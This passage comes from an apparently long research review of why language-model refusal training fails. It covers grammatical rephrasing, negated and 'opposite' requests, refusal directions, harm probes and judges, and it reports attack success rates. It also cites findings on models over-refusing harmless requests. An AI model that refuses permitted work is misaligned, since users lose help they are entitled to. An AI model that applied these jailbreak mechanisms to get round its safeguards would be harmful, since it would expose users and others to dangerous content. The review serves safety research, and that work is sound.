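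The random control cannot rule this out. The researchers selected the feature partly because boosting it strengthens the refusal direction, and they chose how much to boost it by measuring that effect. They did not select the random features this way. A fairer control would use features that strengthen refusal equally but have nothing to do with grammar.

The feature may not be purely grammatical either. Other features that caused refusals had labels such as phrases beginning with "how to", which can appear in questions as well as commands. When Klerings and colleagues repeated the search in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found features labeled "instructions" and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions". Whether a user wants instructions is relevant to harm, because someone who asks how to kill a houseplant is more likely to act on the answer than someone who asks why houseplants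 die. The models may be responding partly to whether the user wants instructions, which grammar indicates only imperfectly.

### Commands in the training data

To explain why grammar would matter, Klerings and colleagues examined three public post-training datasets for the Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 models. They classified the last sentence of each user's message as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the dataset and training stage, and 96% to 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

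These proportions do not explain the failures by themselves. Most of the data consists of ordinary requests that the model should answer, so training on many commands teaches it to answer commands as well as to refuse some. The grammar of the refusal examples should matter more. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples contained a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data. A question was therefore more likely than a command to come from the safety examples, and a model that linked refusal only to grammar should have refused questions more readily. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the commands in the rest of the data outweighed this effect, but they did not test how. They also did not count conditionals, the form for which refusal failed most often.

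Their strongest evidence comes from training three models on a sample of the Tulu 3 data, starting from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first model's training data had no safety examples, the second's had safety examples phrased as commands, and the third's had safety examples in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data for the last two. The table gives attack success rates with ten attempts.

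| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The mixed examples cut the conditional rate from 85% to 8%, which is good evidence that the forms in the safety data affect which forms a model refuses. The results for the model trained on commands also help explain the past-tense effect. That model's attack success rate rose from 0% for commands to 38% for present-tense questions and 58% for past-tense questions, so about two-thirds of the rise came from phrasing the request as a question and a third from the past tense.

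Refusal learned from commands transferred unevenly to other grammatical forms. Compared with the model that saw no safety examples, the rate was 36 points lower for future-tense questions and 31 points lower for present-tense ones, but only 5 points lower for conditionals. How well a model appears to generalize can therefore depend on which new form a researcher tests.

The model without safety examples already had a gap of 52 points between commands and conditionals, and training on commands widened it to 85 points. Some of the gap must therefore come from something other than that training, such as pretraining, the ordinary instruction data, or how easily each form produces an answer that the judge counts as harmful.

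The mixed training raised compliance with harmful commands from 0% to 23%, but average compliance across the eight forms fell from 41% to 12%, and scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Klerings and colleagues suggest that compliance with commands rose because the third model saw fewer refusals of commands and because the rest of its data still consisted mostly of commands to obey. A larger set of safety examples might avoid the trade-off. The comparison should also have included over-refusal, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results show.

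The results may also not apply to the most widely used models or to requests in other languages. Klerings and colleagues tested only English requests and no closed models, whose developers may use far larger and more varied safety data.

### Why negation needs its own test

None of the eight forms contains a negation, and a negated form could not simply be added to the list. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogs ways to test a model by changing its input and predicting the effect on its output. Switching between active and passive voice should leave the answer equivalent, but adding a negation should change it. If someone adds "not" to "which treatments kill a houseplant?", the right answer changes from the damaging treatments to the safe ones. To get the original answer with "not" in the question, the user has to change another word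 too, and a model may respond to that word instead of the negation.

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether negated harmful requests get past refusal training. The closest work is *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which tested 23 models on paired proposals about moral dilemmas, one worded with "should" and the other with "should not", and collected almost 40,000 decisions. None of those decisions involved withholding harmful information.

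*HateCheck* (2020), a test of older hate speech classifiers, offers a better model for the design. It pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that differ as little as possible. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) describes its negation tests, which include 140 cases where negation turns a positive statement into a hateful one and 133 where it turns a hateful statement into a harmless one. A classifier cannot pass both sets by always treating "not" as a sign of safety or always treating it as a sign of danger.

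### A test that would isolate negation

The same principle would work for refusals. Suppose again that a developer has trained a model not to reveal how to kill a houseplant. Two verbs, each with and without "not", give four questions.

| What the answer contains | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging treatments | Which treatments kill a houseplant? | Which treatments does a houseplant not survive? |
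| Safe treatments | Which treatments does a houseplant survive? | Which treatments do not kill a houseplant? |

All four questions are in the present tense and active voice, so they don't differ in the forms that Klerings and colleagues studied. A model that follows the invariance standard should withhold the answer to both questions in the first row and answer both in the second.

Comparing average refusal rates then separates three possible influences: the word "kill", the word "not" and the content of the answer. In an invented example, a model refuses 95% of the "kill" questions, 60% of the "not kill" ones, 35% of the "not survive" ones and 2% of the "survive" ones.

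| Comparison | Average refusal rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill" against "survive" | 77.5% and 18.5% | +59 points |
| With "not" against without | 47.5% and 48.5% | −1 point |
| Damaging answers against safe ones | 65% and 31% | +34 points |

Refusals fell from 95% to 35% between the two questions in the first row, and nearly all of the fall came from removing the word "kill". The word "not" had almost no effect of its own, but a researcher who compared only these two questions might conclude that negation had defeated the refusal training. Training the model on requests without alarming words might improve its refusals much more than training it to handle negation better.

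A model that reacts to keywords and one that ignores "not" would both refuse "kill" and "not kill", so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them. Only the first would list damaging treatments when asked what a houseplant does not survive. Graders would therefore have to record the content of each answer as well as whether the model refused.

Negated requests such as "what should I never do to a houseplant?" also suggest a protective purpose. A second comparison would have to vary that purpose while keeping the negation the same, or the test could mistake a response to apparent good intentions for a response to "never". (Contrast requests would need a separate design, since they ask for two answers at once.)

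The wording of the negation should also vary, because Hasan and colleagues found much lower accuracy with "not" than with a negative adjective. The pairs could go through the grammar and meaning checks that Yoon and colleagues used, plus a check that each question sounds natural.

People should grade at least a sample of the responses. When Elkins and Chun compared an AI judge with human coders on their moral dilemmas, the judge was right 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal, which would be especially misleading in a study of refusals. The test would also need more than the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, which give a margin of error of about 10 points when the refusal rate is near 50%. Results for one attempt and for several should appear separately, so that a small change in each answer doesn't look like a large change in the model's judgment.

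## How recognizing harm and refusing come apart

A model that misses the harm in a request can give the same answer as one that recognizes the harm and complies anyway, so researchers look for the difference in the models' activations. Much of this work builds on the discovery of the refusal direction.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked in these numbers for whatever controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after each request to show that the model's turn comes next, and the researchers recorded the activations there for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then took a difference of means:

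*r* = (average activations for harmful requests) − (average activations for harmless requests)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for requests about killing houseplants and (1, 2) for requests about watering them. Then *r*, the difference between these averages, would be (4, 0). The researchers calculated *r* for every layer and marker token and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

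To test whether this direction causes refusals, they removed it, which in the example means setting the first number to zero everywhere. The models had refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, but they answered many of them after the removal. Adding *r* made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

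Removing the direction did not always produce harmful answers. In a second test, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 23% of requests with its standard safety instructions, compared with 80% without them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later identified several directions that affect refusal independently, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. However, steering along any of the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

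The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so *r* could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the models' mistakes to separate recognizing harm from refusing. They took harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused, and checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or correctly answered harmless ones.

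The result depended on the token. At the last token of the request itself, Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by harm, whatever the model went on to do. At the last marker token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Taking a difference of means at the earlier token gave a harm direction, which in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

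The grouping at the later token could also arise because the model misjudged the harm of exactly those requests it handled wrongly. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a steering test. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, such as how to water a houseplant, the model should say "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

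The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment of harm. The second is weaker, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing. In slides by Zhao and colleagues, the refusal direction also produced "No" for a harmful request, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction may simply make the model say "No". If so, the test can't show whether the model's judgment stayed the same. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering refusal words.

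Still, the study tests whether a model registers harm in the requests it fails to refuse, which the work on grammar did not. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on harmful requests that the models had failed to refuse. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of those that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests. So models sometimes answer requests that they register as harmful.

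### What a harm probe may be detecting

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training, but they identified between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench.

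Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, much as "how to kill a houseplant" might become "how to water a houseplant". The probes labeled most of these harmless requests harmful. When the researchers reworded the same requests to remove the instructional phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Alarming words also caused errors, and the probes labeled 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest harmful.

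These probes had learned from harmful and harmless requests that differed in style, so they could succeed by detecting style. The models may still have had a better representation of harm. Klerings and colleagues gave their probes a harder task, because the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors are also commands and cover similar subjects. This may partly explain why their probes reached only about 70%.

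### Harm compared with alarming words

Refusal itself could depend on alarming words rather than harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests this with an experiment whose word list and labels were fixed in advance. It sorts requests into four groups, according to whether they are harmful and whether they contain alarming words. Two small models refused them at these rates:

| Type of request | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
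|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 66% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 59% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 12% |

Qwen also refused 8% of harmless requests without alarming words. For SmolLM2, a logistic regression estimated the separate effects of harm and wording:

log-odds of refusal = constant + 2.83 × (harmful) + 0.55 × (alarming words)

Each term in parentheses is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Harm therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*<sup>2.83</sup> ≈ 17, and alarming words multiply them by *e*<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.7. The coefficients for Qwen were 5.12 and 2.20, so harm had the larger effect in both models.

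The effect of wording is uncertain. If each SmolLM2 group had 120 requests, as the Qwen groups did, the 7-point difference between the harmful groups has a margin of error of about 12 points. Qwen's much larger difference on harmless requests could partly reflect their sources, since all the alarming ones came from XSTest and all the others came from Alpaca, a general collection. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, so comparing them is fairer, but they contained different requests rather than the same requests with words removed.

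The experiment also led to the retraction of an earlier conclusion that refusal depended on something separate from harm. That conclusion was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, but refusals of harmless but alarming requests had lowered the similarity. The similar figure from Zhao and colleagues is therefore weak evidence unless their steering results support it.

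### Why grammar can still matter

Harm can matter much more than alarming words even though Klerings and colleagues found large effects of grammar, because words and sentence form are different surface features. The requests in AdvBench are all instructions, so the experiment on wording changed the vocabulary and left the form much the same, while Klerings and colleagues changed the form and kept the subject. Wang and colleagues' probes also responded separately to instructional phrasing and alarming words.

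A feature with a small average effect can also decide particular cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when a request scores above 3.75, and that harm adds 3 points, a command adds 1 and an alarming word adds 0.5. A harmful request with an alarming word scores 3.5, so the model refuses it only if it is also phrased as a command.

| Request about killing a houseplant | Score | Response |
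|---|---|---|
| Command with an alarming word | 4.5 | Refuses |
| Command without one | 4.0 | Refuses |
| Conditional with an alarming word | 3.5 | Answers |
| Conditional without one | 3.0 | Answers |

Harm counts for three times as much as grammar here, and no harmless request could reach the threshold. Yet grammar alone determines whether the language model refuses these four requests. If a conditional scored slightly higher, an alarming word could push it over the threshold, so tests that use only commands may underestimate the effect of alarming words in other grammatical forms. This simple scoring model also fits the steering result from the study of grammar, where boosting an "imperative" feature turned harmful answers into refusals much more reliably than it did harmless ones.

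Both kinds of surface feature could affect negated requests. Such requests can also suggest a protective aim, but none of these experiments tested whether that suggestion weakens the harm signal itself.

### Harm or broader moral content

A protective aim might matter more if refusal depends on a broad moral assessment of the request. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether it does in four open models, using pairs of matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgments. Copying activations from one request to the other changed both the model's moral judgment and its tendency to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that represents moral content, or only the harm direction, and measured how much of the full effect remained.

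| Model | Refusal, moral content copied | Moral judgment, moral content copied | Refusal, harm direction copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, moral content accounted for much of the moral judgment but little of the refusal, and harm alone accounted for refusal at least as well. In Llama, moral content accounted for most of both. Removing the refusal direction cut Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60% but hardly changed OLMo's. Qwen's result fell between the two, and Reblitz-Richardson, with only 19 pairs, classified it as indeterminate.

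The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. During that reasoning, its refusal direction was more similar to harm (0.49) than to other moral content (0.13). This evidence is only correlational because the study did not run the copying test on GPT-OSS.

The OLMo result is less certain than it appears in the table. With 42 pairs, a confidence interval for the difference between refusal and moral judgment ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a test of harmful intent, so it is an odd choice for the main test of what causes refusal. The four models also differ in size, training and design, and any of these could explain why Llama differs from the other three.

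The distinction suggests a prediction about negated requests, which combine a good aim with a potentially harmful answer. A model like Llama might give more weight to the aim, while one like OLMo might respond more to the harm, if it detects the harm at all before it starts writing. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

### The same request in six languages

Translating a request changes its words but not its content, so it offers another way to separate recognizing harm from refusing. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. They translated 100 pairs of matched harmful and harmless requests into six languages and calculated a harm direction for each language.

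In the middle layers, the harm directions for the five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal occurred mostly in later layers, and its similarity to the harm direction never exceeded about 0.10. The parts of the network most associated with harm also overlapped across languages in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last layer. A shared harm signal could therefore produce a refusal in one language and not in another. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with an average of 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

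Sarvam-30B evidently detected some harm in every language, but perhaps too weakly in some to trigger a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm. However, while the harm signal had a similar direction across languages, it was about one and a half times as strong in English as in the others. When the researchers strengthened the signal throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases.

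### Recognizing harm while writing

A harm signal may also appear only after a model has started to answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. One left the harm signal in the prompt intact but suppressed refusal, another suppressed the harm signal, and a third, which disguised requests as code, suppressed both. Once the models started answering, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds and moderate for the third.

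Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing what it is writing. However, they calculated the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so harmful answers should score highly on it. The signal shows that information about harm is available while the model writes, but not that the model uses it.

Their training method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), aims to make the model use it. Let *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and let *m* be a target. For a harmful request, training reduces

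*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)

Suppose the target is 0.5 and a request about killing a houseplant gives *p*<sub>harm</sub> = 0.6 and *p*<sub>ref</sub> = 0.1. The harm signal already exceeds the target, so the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, training penalizes either signal when it is positive. HARC applies the same rule to the first part of the answer. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps the model's responses to harmless requests close to the original ones.

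The table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same data and with RepBend, an earlier method that also alters activations. Attack success rates are averages over four kinds of jailbreak, one of which involves repeatedly revising the request, so the averages are not single-attempt rates. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | XSTest | CoCoNot |
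|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 80.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 100% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC cut attack success by more than three-quarters in both models. Over-refusal fell on three of the four measures and rose slightly on the other, and average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. These strong results do not show how much of the benefit comes from coupling. Ordinary training lacked the step that keeps responses to harmless requests close to the original ones, and that step alone could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

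HARC was weakest against requests disguised as code, where attack success fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal but can't create one. It also offers little protection if an attacker can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo it.

Chua and colleagues did not report results for negated requests, and these could be a difficult case. If a model registers harm only while listing things never to do to a houseplant, HARC might stop it from giving damaging detail. It might also stop ordinary safety advice, since the advice mentions the same acts. Measuring the signals at three points would help show which failure a developer needs to fix:

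| Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal while writing | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Strong | Recognition does not lead to refusal |
| Weak | Weak | Strong | Recognition comes too late |
| Weak | Weak | Weak | The model treats the answer as harmless |

HARC is designed for the first two cases. In the third, training would first have to teach the model to recognize when a list of warnings is harmful.

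## Why a request for the opposite can succeed

Researchers have tested contrast requests directly, but they don't appear to have tested negated requests this way. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) found that five models gave harmful answers to about 57% of contrast requests on average. The models gave harmful answers to only 0% to 4% of plain requests, depending on the model and test set.

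### What the 57% figure supports

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the three test sets each had 50 requests. Average success rates ranged from 37% for Llama 2 7B to 73% for GPT-4o, so even the most resistant model refused contrast requests far less often than plain ones. The open models ran without the standing safety instructions that a developer might add.

If a contrast request failed, the researchers tried a second version. The second attempt matters little here because about four-fifths of the successes came on the first try, so the success rate for a single attempt was roughly 45%.

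An answer counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the authors judged it harmful. This makes the count more cautious, but an author is not an independent judge. The two agreed on 93% of the answers, so bias in the author's judgments could shift the figure somewhat but could hardly explain the whole effect.

Why the contrast requests worked is much less certain. They differed from the plain ones in several ways at once, and no version changed only the request for an opposite. The experiment shows that the combination of changes worked, but it cannot establish whether the logical form of the request was responsible.

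Rewording alone probably doesn't explain why contrast requests succeed. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original form and in four rewordings, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5.4% of the originals and to between 4.3% and 7.0% of each reworded set. Across the five models, 5% to 13% of requests that were answered safely in their original form got an unsafe answer in at least one rewording. These effects are far smaller than GPT-4o's rise from 2% to 73% on contrast requests, although the two studies used different test sets and judges.

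Success also varied by subject, from 72% for fraud and deception to 21% for physical harm. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, because the model that helped write the contrast requests sometimes lost the original aim, most often in requests about physical harm. Some answers counted as failures may therefore have been sensible responses to requests that were no longer dangerous.

### Evidence from 2026 models

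There appear to be no published success rates for contrast requests on models released in 2026. The rates would probably vary widely between models, as they do for other jailbreaks. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), attacks made some leading models much less safe but hardly affected the safety of the Claude models.

The closest evidence concerns requests for counterexamples. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to write fallacious replies to 80 claims, such as a personal attack on whoever made the claim. Two of the models sometimes refused, and the table shows how often they did so for each stated purpose.

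| Stated purpose | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 33% |
| Examples for debate students | 0.6% | 0% |
| A political campaign | 85% | 100% |
| Manipulating people | 66% | 100% |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused at most about 1% of requests whatever the purpose. The claim affected refusal rates much less than the purpose did, and average rates for the 80 claims differed by at most 11 percentage points.

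When the stated purpose was teaching, 89% to 99% of the answers named the fallacy they contained. The label helps a student, but anyone could delete it and use the rest. Answering may still be the right decision, because a bad argument does little harm and debate students need examples. The teaching requests also changed the model's role and the format of the answer, so Kanke attributes the result to the structure of the request as a whole. The result shows that recent models can react very strongly to how someone asks for bad content, but it doesn't show that they would write the harmful half of a contrast.

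### The stated subject is harmless

A request for a houseplant care plan and its opposite mentions only a harmless subject. If a model classifies the request mainly by that subject, it might treat the whole task as gardening advice.

If this explanation is right, models should refuse more often when the harmful half is spelled out. Nobody seems to have tested that for contrast requests, but *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested something similar by rewriting 32 requests for help with misconduct to state openly the facts to be concealed. Across eight models, refusals rose from 49% to 65%.

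However, the same models recognized at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct when asked. Many of the answers therefore did not result from a failure to understand what the user wanted. Stating the facts may have strengthened a judgment the models could already make, or it may only have added more of the words that trigger refusals.

Words associated with attacks can lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a cybersecurity competition in which every user was defending a system. Models refused 30.5% of the requests containing such words and 11.2% of comparable requests without them. A contrast request with a mild subject could be refused less often for the same reason, but so could a plain request in equally mild language.

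Sachdeva and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the models overlook harm they could recognize, since instructions to reason about intent or consequences before answering prevented most of the successes. But those instructions also told the models to reject harmful requests, which may partly explain why they worked.

### Refusals come at the start

A model normally writes the good care plan first. By the time it reaches the harmful one, it may have passed the point where it would usually refuse.

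In ordinary safety data, phrases such as "I cannot" nearly always come in the first few words of the answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this tendency refusal position bias. They tested whether models learn it, using 800 responses to six kinds of attack from each of two Llama 3 models.

| Model | Refusal within the first five tokens | Refusal later |
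|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 478 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 441 | 2 |

In the main tests, the 70B model gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests under two of the attacks, so it had many chances to refuse partway through. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues argue that deciding early whether to refuse is a weakness because the request alone may not contain enough information to judge the harm, and because the model has not learned how to stop once it has started answering.

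Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training on complete refusals could still affect mainly the opening. Even before safety training, a model that has written "I cannot help" tends to continue with something that fits. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the next word of the example refusal. Training on examples raises that word's score with a force proportional to

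1 − *p*

Suppose the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.98. Training pushes on the first word with a force of 0.98 and on the later one with a force of only 0.02, so the opening gets nearly all of the training.

The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes probabilities close to 1. In two Llama models, they found that the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which leaves a force of about 0.5. They point out that this is already high for one exact word, because a refusal can continue in many equivalent ways. Still, the proof describes a tendency in these models rather than what must happen.

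Yuan, Jiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to break off and refuse at any point in a harmful answer. Average success across six attacks, some of which revise a request repeatedly, fell from 71% with ordinary safety training to 9%. This is good evidence that where refusals occur in the training data matters, although the new training data also included harmful text that the ordinary data did not. None of the six attacks was a contrast request.

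It is also unclear whether a safe first half makes a model more willing to continue, in addition to delaying the harmful part. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, showed four models examples of helpful answers before a harmful request. When the examples answered harmless requests, harmful compliance rose in some models and fell in others. Preference training was the stage that prevented the increase. This is only a partial test because the examples were separate exchanges, whereas both halves of a contrast belong to one answer.

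The position explanation fits the finding that models can detect harm while they are writing, since a model that detects it halfway through an answer still has to stop. The explanation may fit newer models less well, because a model that reasons before it answers can consider both halves in advance, and OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 depends on the whole answer rather than its opening.

### Writing an opposite takes skill

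A model has to identify which parts of a sound care plan keep the plant alive, and what would happen without them, to write a plan that would kill it. A model that missed the word "opposite" would probably write two ordinary care plans, just as ignoring "never" leads to ordinary advice. The request therefore produces harmful content only if the model can work out how to reverse the sound plan.

Consistent with this explanation, Sachdeva and colleagues found that across five model families, larger versions gave harmful answers more often than smaller ones, by about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on the three test sets. They attribute the difference to the larger models' better reasoning and instruction following.

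But larger models may also have had different safety training. One of the five comparisons was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which belong to different generations. In one published pair of answers, Llama 3.1 8B declined and the 70B version complied. A lack of skill should produce a poor attempt rather than a refusal, so this pair suggests that the models differed in willingness, though one example can't show how common that was.

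Bigger models are not easier to jailbreak across attacks in general. *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families had 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively, and that both smaller and larger versions were safer. This is compatible with the result for contrast requests, which may demand more skill than other attacks.

A model's skill affects the quality of what it writes after its safeguards fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and measured how much worse the models then performed on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on those that required recall. A more capable model that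 agrees to write the opposite plan will therefore probably write a better one, but this doesn't explain why it agreed.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations are compatible. A harmless subject could get the answer started, position bias could keep it going, and skill could determine how harmful the second half is. But they predict different results when an experiment changes one factor at a time.

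| Change | If the harmless subject matters | If position matters | If skill matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the ruinous plan first | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| Describe the ruinous plan openly | More refusals | Little change | Little change |
| Use a more skilled model with similar safety training | Little change | Little change | More complete ruinous plans |

Only the last prediction has been tested at all directly on contrast requests, and the comparison of model sizes did not hold safety training constant. Testing models on harmless contrasts would help to measure skill separately from safety. If a model can't write a convincing opposite to a plan for watering a fern, its failure to write a harmful opposite is weak evidence that it is safe.

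The experiment should also include a request for two acceptable plans, such as one for a sunny room and one for a shady room. That would show whether asking for two things affects refusals even when neither is an opposite.

### Grading an answer that is half safe

All of these tests depend on recognizing a harmful answer, which is harder when half of the answer is good advice. Sachdeva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate GPT-4o's answers to contrast requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The ratings averaged about 1.5, although GPT-4 and the author had counted 73% of the answers as harmful. The researchers then picked out the harmful parts of 30 answers by hand, and those parts averaged about 4.

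The two averages are not directly comparable, because the first includes failed attempts. If the harmful 73% had scored 4 and the rest had scored 1, the overall average would have been

0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1 ≈ 3.2

That is still about twice the score GPT-4 gave, so the safe material probably lowered the ratings. A judge giving one score to an answer with both a care plan and a ruinous plan might average the two or rate the whole answer as plant care advice.

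*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automatic safety judges on Chinese material and found that some relied on the format of the task or the user's apparent intent instead of the content of the answer. Such a judge could make the same error it is supposed to detect, because a harmless subject would mislead both the judge and the model.

As with past-tense requests, the attack success rate depends on how researchers grade the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the average success rate for eight attacks on three models was 68%, 20% and 27% under three different grading procedures.

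### Reconstructing the request from the answer

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, propose a grading method that focuses on what an answer provides. Suppose a user originally asked for ways to kill a houseplant.

1. A language model reads only the answer and writes the request that its content would satisfy. It leaves out anything that the answer merely mentions or declines to provide.
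2. The model writes five similar requests that differ in substance, such as how to keep a houseplant alive or how to kill weeds.
3. It compares the reconstructed request with each alternative and chooses the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The answer counts as harmful if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

The alternatives force the judge to distinguish the requested content from something else on the same subject. An early version of the method without them missed more harmful answers than a standard scoring guide did. The full method missed 30% to 66% fewer.

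Reconstruction also reduced disagreement between judges. When Davis and colleagues asked three small models whether answers complied, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, compared with 36% to 48% when they used reconstruction. Each judge also took part in its own run of the attack, so the remaining spread does not come only from differences in grading.

The method rarely mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer, but it often misses harmful answers that don't reveal enough about the request. Let *r* be the share of answers from which the judge can recover the original request. Let α be the largest share of harmful answers that hide it, and β the largest share of other answers that reveal it. The true attack success rate φ then satisfies

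(*r* − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ *r* / (1 − α)

In one test, α averaged about 0.4 for substantive harmful answers. If *r* were 0.30 and β 0.01, the true rate could be from 29% to 50%.

Davis and colleagues did not test answers that are half safe and half harmful. The reconstructed request is only a sentence or two long, so it might describe the good care plan and omit the harmful one. Splitting the answer and reconstructing a request from each half would reduce that risk. The comparison step should then work well, because under its instructions a request to cause harm and a request to prevent it count as different.

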